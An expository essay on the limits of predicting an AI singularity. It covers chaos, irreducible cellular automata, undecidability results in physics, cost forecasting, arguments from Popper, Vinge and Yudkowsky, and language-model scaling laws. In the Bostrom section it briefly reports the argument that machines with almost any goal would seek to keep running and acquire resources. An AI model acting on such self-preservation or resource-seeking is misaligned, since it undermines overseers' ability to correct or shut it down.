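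Success at prediction in one field also doesn't carry over to another. The theorists who studied hydrogen sulphide had an equation that physicists had tested for almost ninety years, and a crystal made of a few atoms in a repeating pattern. Nobody has an equation like that for AI research. Failures don't carry over either. Lungs became swim bladders over millions of years with nobody there to observe the change, while AI developers can test each machine before they build the next.

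## Mathematical limits on prediction, and what they leave open

Showing that nobody could have predicted an outcome takes a proof, because history can show only that nobody did. Mathematicians have proofs of roughly this kind about three obstacles to prediction. In a chaotic system, small errors grow until a forecast is worthless. In a computationally irreducible system, nobody can learn the outcome faster than by working through every step. A question is undecidable if no algorithm answers it correctly in every case. A system can have one of these features without the others, and each leaves different things predictable.

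### Chaos

Suppose a forecaster knows the present state of a system to within a small error ε. If the system is chaotic, her error grows roughly as εe^(λt), where λ measures how quickly nearby states move apart. If she can tolerate an error of δ, her forecasts are good until about

T ≈ (1/λ) ln(δ/ε)

Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, calls T the prediction horizon. T grows only logarithmically with measurement accuracy, so better measurements extend it little. If errors double every day, instruments a thousand times more accurate add only about ten days, since 2¹⁰ is about 1,000.

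The formula limits forecasts of exact states. Forecasters cannot predict whether it will rain in London on a particular day next July, but they can predict that July will be warmer than January.

Ganguly also argues that no AI agent could calculate its own prediction horizon for every possible chaotic environment. This argument does not rule out an agent learning its horizon in the environments it encounters, as weather forecasters do by checking their old forecasts. To use the formula on a singularity, we would need a value of λ for AI progress, and nobody seems to have measured one.

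### Two rules for colouring cells

Computational irreducibility is easiest to see in a cellular automaton, a row or grid of cells that change colour step by step under a fixed rule. The Game of Life is one. The simplest automata have a single row of black and white cells, and a cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight colourings, and a rule must give black or white for each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. The physicist Stephen Wolfram, who studied them in the 1980s, gave them numbers. With 1 for black and 0 for white, here are two of them:

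```
old cells   111 110 101 100 011 010 001 000
Rule 90      0   1   0   1   1   0   1   0
Rule 30      0   0   0   1   1   1   1   0
```

The bottom lines are the rules' numbers in binary: 01011010 is 90 and 00011110 is 30. Starting from one black cell, the two rules give these rows:

```
        Rule 90              Rule 30
row 0   . . . . # . . . .    . . . . # . . . .
row 1   . . . # . # . . .    . . . # # # . . .
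row 2   . . # . . . # . .    . . # # . . # . .
row 3   . # . # . # . # .    . # # . # # # # .
row 4   # . . . . . . . #    # # . . # . . . #
```

Under Rule 90, a cell turns black if exactly one of its neighbours is black. In Pascal's triangle, each number is the sum of the two above it, and a sum is odd if exactly one of the two is odd. So the black cells in row n match the odd numbers in row n of Pascal's triangle. Row 3 is 1, 3, 3, 1, which gives four black cells, and row 4 is 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, which gives two.

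This lets us work out row 1,000 without computing the rows before it. The numbers in row n are C(n, k), the number of ways to choose k things from n, and C(n, k) is odd exactly when the binary form of k has 1s only in places where n has them. In binary, 1,000 is 1111101000, which has six 1s. Each of those six places can hold a 1 or a 0 in k, so row 1,000 has 2⁶ = 64 black cells. We also know where they are, because C(1000, k) is 2k − 1000 places to the right of the centre.

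Nobody knows a formula like this for the centre column of Rule 30, which begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 and looks random. In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, Wolfram (2019) offered money for answers to three questions: whether the column ever starts to repeat, whether black and white cells are equally common in the long run, and how much computation it takes to find the nth cell. The first billion cells contain no repeating cycle, but one could still begin later. According to MathWorld, Erica Jen proved in 1990 that any two adjacent columns, taken as a pair, never start to repeat, but this leaves open whether a single column can.

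Rule 30 does have a feature that looks easy to predict. The numbers of black cells in its first nine rows are 1, 3, 3, 6, 4, 9, 5, 12 and 7, and MathWorld reports that the number in row n stays very close to n, though this pattern has been observed rather than proven. So we can expect about 1,000 black cells among the 2,001 in row 1,000, even though we can't say what colour the middle one is without doing the computation.

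### No shortcut

*Explaining Emergence* (2023) gives the intuitive meaning of irreducibility as "there is no formula that directly gives step n". It explains that this is inadequate because a system should still count as irreducible if someone can reach step n by a route that differs only trivially from the system's own. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, therefore count a process as irreducible if every way of computing its nth state has to follow approximately the same path as the process itself. They prove that no computation of the nth state of such a process can be faster than the simulation. This is a mathematical version of Bedau's condition for weak emergence.

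Proving that a given system is irreducible is much harder. The irreducibility of Rule 30 is a conjecture, and so is Wolfram's broader view that irreducible systems are common in nature. *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013) also cites work in which irreducibility seems to depend on how one represents the problem.

As the logistic series showed, we can often predict a process that has no known shortcut by running it. A phone can compute the first 1,000 rows of Rule 30 in under a second, and there is no measurement error to grow because we know the starting row exactly. The logistic series with λ = 4, by contrast, is chaotic but has a formula.

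### No algorithm for every case

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will halt or run forever. If a program H could always answer this correctly, we could write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program would halt when given its own text. If it would halt, D runs forever, and if it wouldn't, D halts. When D is given its own text, it therefore halts if it runs forever and runs forever if it halts. This is a contradiction, so H can't exist.

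The theorem rules out a general method that works for all programs, but for many individual programs it is obvious whether they halt. It also applies only when there is no time limit, since anyone can find out whether a program halts within a million steps by running it for that long. Forecasters of a singularity usually ask a question with a deadline, such as whether it will happen by 2050, and undecidability gives no reason to think such questions are unanswerable.

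Physicists have found undecidable questions in their subject. *Undecidable problems in quantum field theory* (2022) traces them to 1986. Two later results matter most here because they concern large-scale properties, and people have used them to argue that such properties don't follow from small-scale laws.

### A magnet that computes

The physicist Philip Anderson argued in a 1972 essay, *More Is Different*, that large systems have properties that are difficult or impossible to deduce from the laws of their parts. In *More Really is Different*, Gu, Weedbrook and colleagues (2008) set out to prove a version of this for the Ising lattice, which is a standard model of a magnet as a grid of "spins", each either 0 or 1. The grid's energy depends on the values of neighbouring spins and on any outside magnetic field. At absolute zero, the spins are in an arrangement with the lowest possible energy.

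Gu and colleagues show how to choose the interactions in a small block of spins so that its lowest-energy arrangement acts as a logic gate. The spins along one edge are fixed as the input, and those along the opposite edge give the output. They tile the plane with these blocks so that successive bands of the lattice display successive steps of a cellular automaton. Some automata, including the Game of Life, can carry out any computation a computer can. The lowest-energy arrangement of such a magnet can therefore record an entire computation, including one that never ends.

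They also add "magnifier" blocks, whose spins are nearly all 0 or nearly all 1 depending on a signal from the automaton. The computation then controls the lattice's magnetisation, which is the proportion of 1s in the whole lattice. An algorithm that calculated the magnetisation of every such lattice could be used to answer undecidable questions about the automaton, so no such algorithm exists. The same is true of several other large-scale quantities.

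Magnetisation is an average, so this result counts against the claim that averages are predictable even when details are not. It is also an exact example of a point from the discussion of supervenience, because the interactions and the fixed spins at the edge determine the magnetisation, but no general method can derive it from them.

However, the proof requires an infinite lattice. Gu and colleagues grant that most scientists would regard any finite system with finite energy as computable. A finite lattice has a finite number of arrangements, so in principle we can list them all and pick the one with the lowest energy. This may be impractical, because even a lattice of 10 by 10 spins has 2¹⁰⁰ arrangements, and checking a billion every second would take about 40 trillion years. Physicists have faster methods that solve a lattice of that size easily, but for some large lattices they may only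 be able to approximate the answer.

Gu and colleagues reply that physicists can't understand real, finite materials without ideas such as phase transitions, which strictly apply only to infinite ones. They may be right, but a forecaster may need only a numerical prediction, not an understanding of the system.

### A gap that opens without warning

Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf (2015), in *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap*, proved a similar result for quantum materials. The spectral gap is the least energy needed to lift a system out of its lowest state, and it determines much of how a material behaves when cold. A material is gapped if this energy stays above some fixed positive amount however large the sample is. In a gapless material, the energy levels crowd together just above the lowest as the sample grows, until they form a continuous range.

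Cubitt and colleagues construct a family of square grids whose particles interact only with their neighbours, and encode a computation in the lowest-energy state of each grid. The energy gap above that state is at least 1 if the computation halts, and there is no gap if it runs forever. An algorithm that could tell gapped grids from gapless ones in every case would therefore solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

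Their result bears on any forecast that extrapolates from small systems to large ones. One of these systems looks gapless on a small grid and continues to look gapless as the grid grows, until a gap of 1 appears at some size. That size can be arbitrarily large, and no algorithm can calculate it for the whole family. Cubitt and colleagues conclude that extrapolation from finite sizes "must fail in general". Of the results here, this is the closest to what believers in an unpredictable singularity have in mind, which is a steady trend followed by a jump without warning.

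But "in general" means that no method works for every system, not that extrapolation usually fails. Physicists have proved that some important models are gapped and that others are gapless. For any particular grid size, one can in principle calculate the gap directly and so determine whether it has opened by that size. Cubitt and colleagues describe their models as highly artificial, with an enormous number of possible states for each particle, and didn't know whether the effect would survive small changes to the interactions.

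Later work has extended and qualified the theorem. *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap in One Dimension* (2018) extends it from grids to chains of particles. *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D* (2026) finds, as its title indicates, that the behaviour in those chains is unstable under small changes. If small disturbances usually destroy the effect, it may never occur in a real material. *The bulk spectral gap is certifiable from above but uncomputable from below* (2026) shows that, for a closely related gap, an algorithm can produce upper limits that converge on the true value, but no algorithm can do the same with lower limits or determine in every case how close the upper limits are.

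### Predicting a blurred picture

The air in an office contains about 10²⁵ molecules, and *Prediction* (2010) notes that each one's path becomes unpredictable after a few collisions. The pressure on the window still stays steady, because the molecules push on it almost independently and their random differences nearly cancel. With N independent contributions, the total typically varies by about one part in √N, or about 3 parts in 10 trillion here.

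Physicists call this kind of simplification coarse-graining. They replace a detailed description with a less detailed one that follows its own rules, as in Shalizi's example of the gas. Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld tried it on all 256 of the simplest cellular automata, first in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004) and then at greater length in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006). Their method goes like this:

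1. Divide the row into blocks of N cells.
2. Choose a way to blur the blocks, by giving each of the 2ᴺ possible patterns a colour and using fewer colours than there are patterns.
3. For every possible set of three neighbouring blocks, run the original rule for N steps and note the new colour of the middle block.
4. Check that blocks with the same three colours always give the same result. If they do, these results are the coarse rule. If they don't, try another blur or another block size.

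Write f for the original rule, g for the coarse rule and P for the blur. If the check succeeds, then for any starting row a and any number t of coarse steps,

P(fᴺᵗ(a)) = gᵗ(P(a))

Running the original automaton and blurring the result gives exactly the same picture as blurring the first row and running the coarse rule.

Israeli and Goldenfeld give Rule 146 as one example. Under this rule, a cell is black at the next step if it and its two neighbours are 111, 100 or 001, where 1 means black, and the pattern looks random. They group the cells into blocks of three and count a block as black only if all three cells are. The blocks then follow Rule 128, a very simple rule under which a block stays black only if it and both its neighbours are black.

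We can check this by hand. Five cells determine whether three cells in a row turn black. For all three to do so, every three neighbouring cells among the five must be 111, 100 or 001. The first group can't be 001, because the second would then begin with 01, and none of these patterns does. It can't be 100 either, because the second group would have to be 001 and the third would begin with 01. So the first group is 111, and only 111 can follow it, which means all five cells were black. By the same reasoning, those five came from seven black cells, and the seven from nine, which form three black blocks side by side.

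A black bar 300 cells wide loses one cell at each end every step, so it will be exactly 100 cells wide after 100 steps. We can predict this without knowing anything about the disorder around it. Changing a few of the surrounding cells can alter the detailed pattern without limit, but the blurred picture stays the same as long as no block becomes or stops being all black.

Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained 240 of the 256 rules. The 16 they couldn't coarse-grain were Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their variants with left and right swapped, black and white swapped, or both. They didn't know whether a more powerful computer would have succeeded or there was a deeper obstacle.

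That count is less impressive than it sounds, because an exact coarse rule isn't always simple. Rule 110 can carry out any computation, and it was the only one of the 256 rules that they knew had been proved irreducible. With blocks of six cells, they could reduce its 64 patterns only to 63 colours. They did find a predictable version, but it is trivial. Rule 110 never produces the pattern 01010, so if we colour that pattern black and every other pattern white, the blurred row is entirely white after one step. Rule 146 better illustrates predictable order in apparent disorder, but nobody had proved it irreducible.

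A more satisfying case is a universal automaton with 14 colours that Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik designed. Their design left some cases of the rule unspecified, and Israeli and Goldenfeld completed it by having cells keep their colour in those cases. Grouping the cells in blocks of two gives a four-colour version in which nothing ever changes. This version represents only three kinds of lasting structure. So a system can be undecidable in full detail and still have a large-scale description that is easy to predict.

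Israeli and Goldenfeld suspect that almost every automaton has a coarse version at a large enough scale. The full table for Rule 146 in blocks of three lists a three-cell result for each of 512 cases, or 1,536 bits, but the eight bits of the original rule determine all of it. As the blocks grow, the table gets longer but its information content stays the same, so the table becomes more regular. Their numerical experiments support the idea, but they have no proof.

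### Which averages will matter?

Someone who believes in emergence can object that coarse-graining helps only if we know what to track. Israeli and Goldenfeld had to search for their coarse-grainings, and Kauffman argued that in evolution nobody can say in advance which quantities will matter.

Palessandro (2026) makes this objection precise in *Prestatability in the Macroscopic Limit*. A system could have an endless list of hidden bits and one bit on display. At each step, it may copy a hidden bit to the display, so to predict the display we need to know which hidden bits it will copy. If it copies them in order, we know when each will matter. But if it runs every computer program in parallel, a little at a time, and copies bit n only when program n halts, we have a complete list of the quantities that could ever matter, but no algorithm can tell us, for every one of them, whether it ever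 will.

This limit is real and differs from ordinary unpredictability. But Palessandro shows that it disappears in finite systems, where an exhaustive search would find the answer, although the search may be infeasible in practice. Even in his infinite example, anyone can compute which bits will matter at a given time by running the system up to then.

### Limits on learning machines

*Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) reports that neural networks only four units wide can carry out any computation if we keep feeding their output back in. Questions about what such a network will ever do are therefore undecidable in general.

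*Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) considers gradient descent, the standard way to train a network by repeatedly adjusting it to reduce its error. Gradient descent would take an impractical number of steps to learn some tasks that a network could perform, such as reporting whether an odd number of bits in a hidden selection are 1. According to the paper, gradient descent may still learn most tasks efficiently, so the worst case is weak evidence about the tasks that matter for AI research.

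In some optimisation problems, the limit depends on the precision required. *Trustworthy AI in numerics* (2025) describes problems in which an algorithm can get within some distance of the best solution, but no algorithm can reliably get closer. According to the paper, the same probably holds for computing neural networks.

Coarse-graining has had some success here too. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamical coarse-graining of neural-network training*, studied a network of 240 artificial neurons with three adjustable numbers each, 720 in all, as it learned three examples. They replaced the 720 numbers with 15 averages and derived equations for how the averages change. The equations reproduced the network's outputs on the three examples with an error of about 10⁻¹³. They are exact only while no neuron switches on or off for any of the examples, and the run was short enough that none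 did.

The 15 averages don't determine what the network would do with any other input. Wang and colleagues prove that, for a large class of these networks, an exact summary of the whole input-output behaviour needs at least two thirds as many numbers as the network itself, which is at least 480 here. Whether a summary is good enough depends on what we want to predict.

*Training, learning and inference* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It compares thirteen runs of nanoGPT, a program for training small language models, at points when the models had similar prediction errors or similar accuracy. The models could still develop different abilities afterwards. A model's overall error often falls smoothly enough to extrapolate, but on this evidence it doesn't determine which abilities the model will develop next.

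### What a proof about a singularity would need

A system's aggregates may be predictable even when its details provably are not. Gu and colleagues showed that aggregates can be undecidable too, but this needed a separate proof for a particular kind of infinite magnet, so we can't assume it holds for every complicated system.

A singularity looks more like an aggregate than a detail, because its definition doesn't depend on which laboratory builds the first machine that improves on its designers, or on what the machine's code looks like. Its date might still depend on a detail. The pressure of a gas is predictable because its molecules act almost independently, but AI researchers copy one another, and a single discovery might set off an intelligence explosion years before it would otherwise have come.

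Nobody has proved that the arrival of a singularity is undecidable, or that it is predictable. Proving it undecidable would require describing an infinite family of possible AI programmes, defining exactly what counts as a singularity in each, and encoding the halting problem in the result. Even that proof would not settle whether a singularity happens by 2050. To prove that a singularity is predictable, someone would have to find a coarse rule that AI progress obeys and show that the details the rule omits cancel out or don't matter.

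## Predicting future discoveries and smarter minds

People often confuse two well-known arguments for unpredictability with the argument from emergence. Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict history because it depends on discoveries nobody has made yet. Vernor Vinge argued that people cannot foresee what much smarter minds will do. Neither argument depends on emergence, so either could be right even if everything about a machine followed from its parts by simple arithmetic.

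### Popper's argument

Popper was attacking what he called historicism, the belief that history follows laws from which we can foretell its course. One of his main examples was Marx's theory that capitalism must give way to socialism. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, sets out the argument as Popper summarised it in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957):

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
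2. We cannot predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
3. So we cannot predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no theoretical history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. So historicism fails, because it needs such a theory.

The argument depends almost entirely on step 2. Popper found it convincing because "we cannot know today what we shall only know tomorrow". The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre later illustrated this with a story. A man in the Stone Age predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. His friend asks what a wheel is, so the man describes the rim, the hub and the axle. His prediction can no longer come true, because he has just invented the wheel himself.

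McDonough gives the example of Thomas Malthus, who used the food supply and population trends of his day to predict mass starvation. Malthus could not have known what people would later learn about growing food and limiting births.

Logically, Popper's sentence establishes very little, not even that tomorrow's knowledge will include anything we don't already have. Popper knew he needed more, and he offered a proof that no predictor, whether a scientist or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. A predictor that has worked out what its results will be already has them. He thought the proof also covered whole societies of predictors.

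Suppose a team sets out to calculate more digits of π than anyone has before. Nobody can say what the last digit will be until a computer has found it, but the team can estimate quite well when the computer will finish. Popper's proof rules out only predicting the digit. The man in the Stone Age could likewise have predicted, without inventing anything, that somebody would find an easier way to move heavy loads within ten years. "Machines will design better machines than people can" is the same kind of prediction, since it describes what the machines will do but not how.

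Popper said that his argument doesn't rule out every kind of social prediction. Economists, for example, can still predict that certain developments will follow under certain conditions. A forecast of a singularity from its inputs has the same form: if computing power and research effort grow at a given rate, machines will reach a given ability by about a given year. Popper's argument doesn't settle whether evidence can support such a forecast.

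Knowing whether the conditions will hold is often harder, and the forecast itself can affect them. McDonough points out that capitalists could read Marx, learn where their system was weak, and head off the revolution he had predicted. A forecast of a singularity might prompt investment that hastens it or laws that delay it. Such effects can also make a forecast more accurate. Chip makers treated Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, as a target, which probably helped keep it true.

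### Deutsch's version

The physicist David Deutsch extended Popper's argument in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He distinguishes prediction from prophecy, by which he means claiming to know things that depend on knowledge nobody has created yet. In his view, we can't even assign probabilities to such things because, as Kauffman said of exaptations, nobody can list the possible outcomes. People in 1900 had never thought of nuclear power or the internet, so they had no view on how likely either was.

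People have used this argument against forecasts of AGI. In 2022 a philanthropic fund offered prizes for essays that would change its estimates of when AGI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. One entrant replied that any such estimate was prophecy. He wrote that probabilities work in poker, but that the growth of knowledge is like a game with infinitely many cards, in which new ones such as a 14 of squares keep appearing.

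The same essay predicted that AGI would be much harder to build than people believe. That is a vague forecast about timing, but still a forecast, and the argument from new cards ought to rule it out too.

### Forecasting costs without knowing the inventions

If Deutsch were right about probabilities in general, nobody could reliably forecast how fast a technology will improve, because improvements come from inventions nobody has made yet. Researchers have tested this claim with old price records.

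Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, collected the costs of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, over periods of 10 to 39 years. They compared six formulas by hindcasting. This means that they pretended to be in some past year, fitted each formula to the data up to that year, and compared its forecasts with what happened next. Two of the formulas matter here. In the general form of Moore's law, the cost p falls exponentially with time t:

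p = Be^(−at)

In Wright's law, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed for aeroplanes in 1936, cost depends on x, the total number of units that manufacturers have ever made:

p = Bx^(−w)

If w is 0.32, for example, costs fall by about 20 per cent each time x doubles.

Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's law came close behind. A formula that combined the two fitted past data well but gave the worst forecasts, so poor that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. Someone forecasting AI who adds variables to a formula until it fits past data runs the same risk.

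Errors grew with the length of the forecast. Nagy and colleagues found that the square root of the logarithmic error grew by about 2.5 per cent a year, which doesn't mean that a ten-year forecast is only 25 per cent out. Using prices up to 2009, they expected electricity from home solar panels to cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error of a factor of two in either direction. For 2030 they expected 2 cents, with an expected error of more than a factor of five.

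The near tie between the two laws has a simple explanation. Production usually grows exponentially, so that x = Ae^(gt). If we solve this for t and put the result into Moore's law, we get Wright's law with

w = a/g

When production grows at a steady rate, the two laws make the same forecasts. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found that Wright's law did only slightly better, and that the two laws usually erred in the same direction by similar amounts.

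This limits what we can learn about a singularity from the price records. Wright's law forecasts prices from production, an input that stands for people's effort, while Moore's law forecasts them from time alone. Both work about equally well, so the records show that progress is fairly regular but are weak evidence that the inputs cause it. We would learn more from technologies whose production fell sharply, but Nagy and colleagues had few of those.

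Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, made the more direct test of Deutsch's claim, because they forecast probabilities. Let y be the logarithm of a technology's cost. They assumed that it changes each year by a steady amount μ plus a random shock n:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

To forecast τ years ahead, they took the average yearly change over the last m years and extended it. If the typical size of the shocks is K, the model implies that

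average of (error/K)² = (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The formula includes τ because shocks accumulate, and τ²/m because a few years of data give only a rough estimate of the trend. With m = 5, the typical error is about 1.5K after one year, 7.7K after ten and 14K after twenty.

They made every forecast of up to twenty years that their records allowed, 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies. The squared errors were about twice as large as this formula implies, because a good year tends to be followed by another good one. When they added a single number to allow for this, the same for every technology, the predicted spread of errors matched the real one well. They chose that number to fit the errors, so the match is partly built in, but one number could easily have failed to fit so many technologies at every horizon from one to twenty years.

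For solar panels, which cost 82 cents per watt in 2013, the adjusted model gives a median price of about 15 cents in 2030. It gives a 95 per cent chance that the price will be between about 2 cents and $1.13, and about a 5 per cent chance that it will be no lower than in 2013. The forecast doesn't require knowing how engineers will make the panels cheaper. Farmer and Lafond accept that every technology has its own history and that trends sometimes break. Their forecast errors include these breaks, which weren't common or large enough to make the forecasts useless.

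So we can sometimes assign probabilities to the results of future discoveries. But there are several reasons not to assume that this success will extend to a singularity.

Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped the 13 that had not clearly improved, including nuclear power, which had become more expensive. They based this choice on each technology's whole record, which a forecaster in 1960 would not have had. For decades, experts' forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three.

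The technologies that improved fastest were also the most erratic. The cost of a transistor fell by about 39 per cent a year, with yearly shocks of around 27 per cent. The cost of DNA sequencing fell by about 57 per cent a year, but a typical shock could more than double or halve it relative to the trend. Beer was among the easiest to forecast. If AI follows the same pattern, its rapid progress is a reason to expect wide margins of error in forecasts.

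The errors can also be biased toward too much or too little progress. There is some evidence that Farmer and Lafond's method overestimated progress in forecasts more than eleven years ahead. The review *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) describes a comparison for six energy technologies in which both the experts and the formulas underestimated how fast costs would fall.

Most importantly, these forecasts predict the cost of products that already existed. In 1930, nobody could have predicted the invention of solar panels from their cost records, because there were none yet. Forecasters have done worse at naming the next important invention. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* found that the magazine *Technology Review* forecast breakthrough technologies poorly, and suggests that forecasters might do better by watching which components are improving rapidly.

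Deutsch could therefore reply that AGI isn't a cheaper version of something we have. He wrote in 2012 that perhaps a single idea stood between us and AGI, though it would have to be one of the best ideas ever. Price records are of little help in dating a singularity that depends on one great idea, but they are a much better guide if it needs many small improvements. We can't work out from Popper's logic which it will be, and anyone who says machines will never reach AGI without the idea is already making a prediction from the inputs.

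### The opaque wall

Vinge wrote that science-fiction writers were the first to feel the wall across the future. They had once set their galactic empires millions of years ahead, but now, when they tried to extrapolate carefully, they soon reached a world they could not imagine.

He thought this was because the minds in that world would differ from ours in more than speed. A human mind running a million times faster would be only "weakly superhuman". To suggest what a stronger kind might be like, he asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast, would reach a human insight after a thousand years of dog life. If it wouldn't, then we may be in the dog's position relative to our successors, and more time to think won't help us.

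Several contributors to the 1998 discussion of Vinge's essay rejected the wall. Bostrom pointed out that the claim is strong, because it means that we can't know anything about the world after a singularity, not just that we don't. If we believed this, we would have no reason to try to make a singularity go well, since we could never tell which of our actions would help. He also thought the idea had become a "mental block". Hanson agreed, and added that Vinge plainly didn't believe it himself, because he admitted that he liked to think about what would come afterwards.

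Bostrom mainly replied that we may be able to predict a superintelligence's goals even when we can't predict its methods. People will build the first one, or become it, so they should be able to influence what it values. It will then have the technology to make the world fit those values. If only a few sets of values are likely, only a few outcomes are likely. He admitted that we might not know what an outcome would look like in detail. For example, we might know that a superintelligence wanted as much pleasure in the universe as possible but have no idea how to arrange matter to produce it.

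This reply assumes that the builders succeed in giving the machine the values they intend. Bostrom mentioned in 1998 that they might make a serious mistake, and in *Superintelligence* (2014) he treated this as a central difficulty. But he also argued that we can predict some of a machine's behavior without knowing its goals. Almost any goal is easier to achieve if the machine keeps running and has more resources, so we can expect machines with very different goals to seek both.

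Hanson disputed Vinge's claim that posthumans would be as far beyond us as we are beyond goldfish. He argued that goldfish don't understand us because, unlike people, they can't think abstractly at all. The theory of computation sharply distinguishes systems that can express and calculate almost anything, given enough time, from systems that can't, and slow and fast computers both belong to the first group. He saw no reason to think that describing the new minds would require concepts that nobody could explain to us.

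That is a good answer to the claim that we could never understand a superintelligence, but predicting one is harder than understanding it. A student can follow a proof she could never have found. Similarly, if we need a smarter mind to explain its plan to us, we haven't predicted the plan.

Deutsch agrees with Hanson on this point. He thinks people are "universal explainers" who can understand anything that any mind can understand, given enough time and memory. Deutsch is one of the best-known defenders of Popper's argument, yet he rejects the premise of Vinge's, so anyone who wants to use both arguments has to explain how they fit together.

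The physicist Michael Nielsen added that we can learn a good deal about what no mind will ever do. If relativity is right, even a superintelligence can't send signals faster than light. He also noted that in 1982 physicists used only equations known since the 1920s to prove that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. We may be able to find more such limits without new physics.

### Predicting the winner but not the moves

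Yudkowsky used chess to show how much we can predict about a smarter mind. If you play against a world champion, you can predict with great confidence that you will lose, even though you can't predict the champion's moves. If you could always predict them, you would play as well as the champion.

Chess players can even put a number on this. In the Elo rating system, a player rated R₁ who meets a player rated R₂ should on average score

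E = 1/(1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. With an advantage of 800 points, the stronger player should score about 0.99 per game. A club player who understands none of the champion's plans can do this calculation.

Yudkowsky extended the example. Suppose you assign a probability to each move the champion might make, and over many games your probabilities turn out to be accurate. A machine then replaces the champion and picks its moves at random using exactly your probabilities. Your forecasts of single moves are as accurate as before, but you would expect to do much better against the machine. You also know that the champion's moves, whatever they are, will lead to a win.

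This kind of prediction depends on knowing what the stronger player wants, since a champion who was trying to lose would lose. We can usually assume that a chess player wants to win, but we can't take a superintelligence's goals for granted, so Yudkowsky's point is most useful when combined with some answer to Bostrom's question about values.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy turned the point about moves into a proof in 2019. If a person could accurately predict every decision of a superintelligence, that person could make the same decisions, and so would be as intelligent as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person, so nobody can predict all its decisions.

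The proof doesn't quite work, because someone with a copy of a chess program can predict its every move by running the copy, and may still be a terrible player. If we count the person and the copy together as being as strong as the program, the proof shows only that people can't predict a smarter system unaided. Yampolskiy's conclusion is also narrower than Vinge's wall. He says that we can't precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a smarter system, even if we know its goals. We may still be able to predict some of its actions, and to predict that it will achieve its goals.

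The computer scientist Nick Szabo objected instead to the definition. If a singularity is a point past which we can't predict, he wrote, then the stock market is "an ongoing, rolling singularity", and so is most of the weather. He asked what was new about an unpredictable future. His criticism is fair, but his examples also show how much we can know about things we call unpredictable. Nobody can say what share prices will do tomorrow, yet investors know roughly how much they tend to move in a day. Vinge worried that we wouldn't know even that much about the future past a singularity, and couldn't say whether there would still be people.

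### Why the wall doesn't hide the date

Vinge's argument applies only once a mind smarter than ours is at work. Until then, the researchers and machines that determine how fast AI improves are no smarter than we are, so the argument is no reason to distrust a forecast of when the first smarter machine will appear. Vinge himself saw no difficulty in making such a forecast.

The boundary won't be perfectly sharp, because machines may surpass people at some tasks, such as designing chips, well before they surpass them at everything else. If a singularity includes the whole chain of machines that design better machines, minds smarter than ours will do the later design work. We couldn't foresee their designs, so the speed of the chain could be harder to forecast than its start.

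Even then, people could measure the results. The best chess programs have been stronger than any human for about twenty years, and no grandmaster can reliably predict their moves. Yet testers can tell which program is stronger, and by roughly how many rating points, by having the programs play thousands of games against one another.

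## Experiments on language models

Developers of language models can test whether new abilities are predictable from their inputs in a way that isn't possible with historical events. They choose the inputs, train a series of models from small to large, and check whether the small ones would have let them predict what the large one could do. This is the closest thing we have to a controlled experiment on the question.

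Language models learn to predict text, which is split into tokens, each a word or part of a word. As a model gets better at prediction, it picks up abilities that nobody programmed into it, such as adding numbers or answering questions about law. Researchers control the number of parameters N (the adjustable numbers inside the model), the number of training tokens D, and the amount of computation C, which is roughly 6ND operations.

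### Forecasting the loss

A model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next token. If the model gave a probability p to the token that came next, its loss on that token is −ln p. Researchers average this loss over a large body of text. A probability of one half gives a loss of about 0.69, and one in eight gives about 2.08.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that a language model's loss falls along simple curves called power laws as models, datasets and training runs grow. Some of the curves held across more than a ten-millionfold increase in scale. Details such as the number of layers made little difference within wide limits.

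A fitted formula of this kind is called a scaling law. A widely used one comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its training data became, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by the limited number of parameters, and the third is the loss added by the limited data. To find the five constants, researchers train many smaller models and choose the values that best fit their losses. They can then put in the N and D of a model that nobody has built to predict its loss. If α were 0.3, for example, each doubling of N would cut the second term by about 19 per cent and leave the other two unchanged.

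The best-known forecast of this kind is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI fitted a simpler formula,

L(C) = aC^b + c

to models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. Here b is negative, and c is a floor that no amount of computing gets below. Suppose the small runs show that each tenfold increase in computing removes 20 per cent of the loss above the floor. Four more tenfold increases should then leave 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent, of it. OpenAI made its real forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any results from that run. It tested the forecast on a body of computer code that GPT-4 had not trained on, and describes the match as highly accurate, though it shows this on a graph and doesn't put a number on the error.

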